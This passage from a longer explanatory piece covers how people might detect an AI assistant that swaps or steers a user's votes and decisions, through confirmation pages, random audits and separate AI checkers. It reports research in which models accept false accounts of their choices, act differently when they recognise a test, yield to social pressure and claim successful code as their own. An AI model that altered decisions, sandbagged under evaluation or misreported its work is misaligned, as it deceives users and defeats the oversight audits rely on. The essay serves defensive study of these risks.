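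*Phrase-Verified Voting* (2021) describes a low-tech scheme that would suit a small shareholders' meeting. Each voter chooses a phrase and submits it with their vote, and the organisers publish all the pairs. If Ruth submitted "purple teapot" and voted against, she would know that something had gone wrong if the list showed only "purple teapot, for". But if another voter had also chosen "purple teapot" and voted against, somebody could change one of the two votes, and both voters would find the remaining "purple teapot, against" and assume it was theirs. The scheme also works only if people check the list, and if Ruth wrote down her vote with her phrase.

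### Showing both options again

After most of the laboratory swaps, participants could see only one of the two options. A confirmation page could show both and mark the one on record, so Ruth would only have to recognise her choice. That should make a swap easier to notice, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

Putting the information on the screen isn't enough by itself. Most people in Yang's investment story sent the wrong letter even though its full text was in front of them. A line reading "You asked to cancel, but this letter is for a suspension" would have shown them the difference.

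A stricter version would show Ruth both options without telling her which is on record, and ask her to choose again. She would have to do this before opening the digest, because accepting a false record can change her preference. This check would produce many false alarms. In the political experiments, more than one in ten of the opinions that hadn't been altered changed sides anyway. At that rate, Ruth might answer more than 100 out of 1,000 decisions differently for reasons of her own, and only one because of the assistant. She might be glad to reconsider some of those, but she couldn't treat a changed answer as proof of a fault.

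### Random audits

Wallach proposes that auditors visit ballot-marking devices during an election, enter choices they have noted in advance, and compare the printout with their notes. They then keep the test ballot out of the ballot box. If a machine alters a share *p* of ballots, the chance that *n* audits find at least one alteration is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This reverses the formula for Ruth's missed swaps, though here an auditor who compares two pieces of paper misses almost nothing. Officials need about 300 audits to have a 95% chance of exposing a machine that alters 1% of ballots, however many people vote.

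Ruth's assistant alters one decision in a thousand, so catching a change would take about 3,000 audits. These could cover all of her decisions for 15 days, or one decision from each of 3,000 customers. Auditors also don't have Ruth's reason to doubt themselves, because they know what they pressed and can film themselves pressing it.

Random sampling works badly if the alterations are concentrated in a few kinds of decision. Suppose the assistant handles everything correctly except votes on executive pay, which make up ten of Ruth's 73,000 decisions a year. A random sample of 3,000 decisions would probably contain none of them. Auditors therefore need to sample votes and large payments separately from groceries, and at a higher rate.

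The assistant also must not behave differently during a test. Wallach warns that malicious software could watch the clock and misbehave only on election day, so he wants audits during the election itself. This is a bigger problem with AI. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) points to research documenting that leading models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated. The safest tests look exactly like ordinary customer use.

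### Asking another AI to compare

A few lines of code can check whether "against" became "for", but checking a letter requires judgment, such as deciding whether suspending an investment is the same as cancelling it. Another AI is the obvious candidate for that task.

Wu tested whether AI models would notice a false account of their own choices. Each of 15 models chose the better of two chatbot answers and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model that it had chosen the other answer and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted at most 1.5% of the false accounts, while the other six accepted between 4% and 33%.

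The models could do this partly because their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu had them first state a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to about 52%. Three other models also became significantly worse, while six stayed near perfect. This is some evidence that writing down reasons protects against substitution, at least for machines.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and told the model to reconsider. The median acceptance rate across 13 models was 91%. Giving way isn't always a mistake when two answers are about equally good. But a checker is useless if it withdraws a report that Ruth's letter is wrong because the assistant disagrees. It should send its findings straight to Ruth without discussing them with the assistant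 first.

All 15 models are older than today's best systems, and several were small versions even when new, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. The test also differs from a checker's job, because a checker compares a person's instruction with an outcome rather than defending its own choice.

Even a much better model can compare only the information it has. In one experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model to choose secretly among ten options. They found no hidden choice to recover, and the model's later answers were spread across all ten. When the researchers wrote into the conversation that the secret choice was number 8, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. A checker that has lost the original instruction may still answer confidently about what Ruth wanted, but it will be guessing.

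The checker should also be separate from the assistant. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it was shown that answer as its own. The bias almost disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to a different model. An assistant that reviews its own letters would therefore start out biased toward approving them.

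### Whether a model disowns words put in its mouth

An AI checker or assistant can also have its answers swapped, if someone edits its earlier messages. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025. The experimenter showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When then asked whether they had meant to say that word, the models usually said it was an accident.

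Lindsey then recorded the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to bread and added it to the model's activity while it was reading the original sentence. With this change, the model more often claimed that it had intended the word and invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern for another word didn't have this effect, and neither did adding the bread pattern after the forced answer.

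This looks much like Wegner's conditions for feeling that one has willed an act, since the planted thought had to fit the word and come before it, though the resemblance doesn't show that a model feels anything or that people work the same way. The result shows that the model wasn't judging only from the text, and that someone with access to its internal activity could make it claim words it hadn't chosen. Lindsey calls such abilities highly unreliable, and in a related test the best models detected a planted concept only about 20% of the time.

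Wang and colleagues followed this up in June 2026 with longer insertions. They asked models everyday questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept only those that a model answered consistently. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite answer into the model's reasoning, its reply or an earlier turn of the conversation. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether any of its text came from someone else, it flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text.

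Opus 4.5 often went back to its usual preference without identifying the insertion. Warnings made models detect more insertions but also raise more false alarms. When asked only to continue a conversation with a replaced turn, nearly all models did so without comment.

The models also relied heavily on style. Claude models caught more inserted reasoning when another model had reworded it, and hidden formatting marks revealed the origin of some texts. A reversed vote has no such stylistic cues. Some models were also more likely to claim coding work as theirs if it had succeeded, which makes their reports about their own work less reliable.

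G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied how Llama-3.1-70B compares the text of its answer with what it intended to say. When asked to think of a food and discuss it, the model effectively settles on a topic before its first word. The researchers inserted "Haggis is" at the start of the answer, and the model could later report the insertion. They then replaced its stored internal state for the question with the state from a request to describe haggis. Once the stored intention matched the text, the model stopped reporting an insertion.

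The replacement worked even when it was made just before the model gave its verdict, so the model seems to compare its intention with its words only when it is about to report on them. A checker may therefore have the information it needs to detect a substitution but not report one unless asked. Llama-3.1-70B is well behind the frontier, and newer models may work differently.

### When the record and the choice agree

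None of these methods can detect steering, because each relies on a mismatch between two pieces of evidence about the same decision, and steering doesn't create one. If the assistant has steered Ruth to "for", her written reasons will support that vote. She will probably choose "for" again when she sees both options, and even the best AI checker will correctly report that the company received the vote she cast.

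The same is true once she has accepted so many swaps that she has come to agree with them, so comparing records is most useful early, while the records still differ.

To detect steering, someone needs something outside the decision to compare it with. Ruth could record her opinion before the assistant shows her anything, as the participants in one of the autocomplete experiments did weeks before the writing task. She could then see any later shift towards the assistant's side, but she couldn't tell whether a slanted summary or a good argument had caused it.

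A company could instead randomly give half its customers a summary that opens with the profits and the other half one that opens with the award. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second voted for the plan, the choice of opening would have changed about 15 votes in every hundred, but the company still couldn't tell whether Ruth's vote was one of them.
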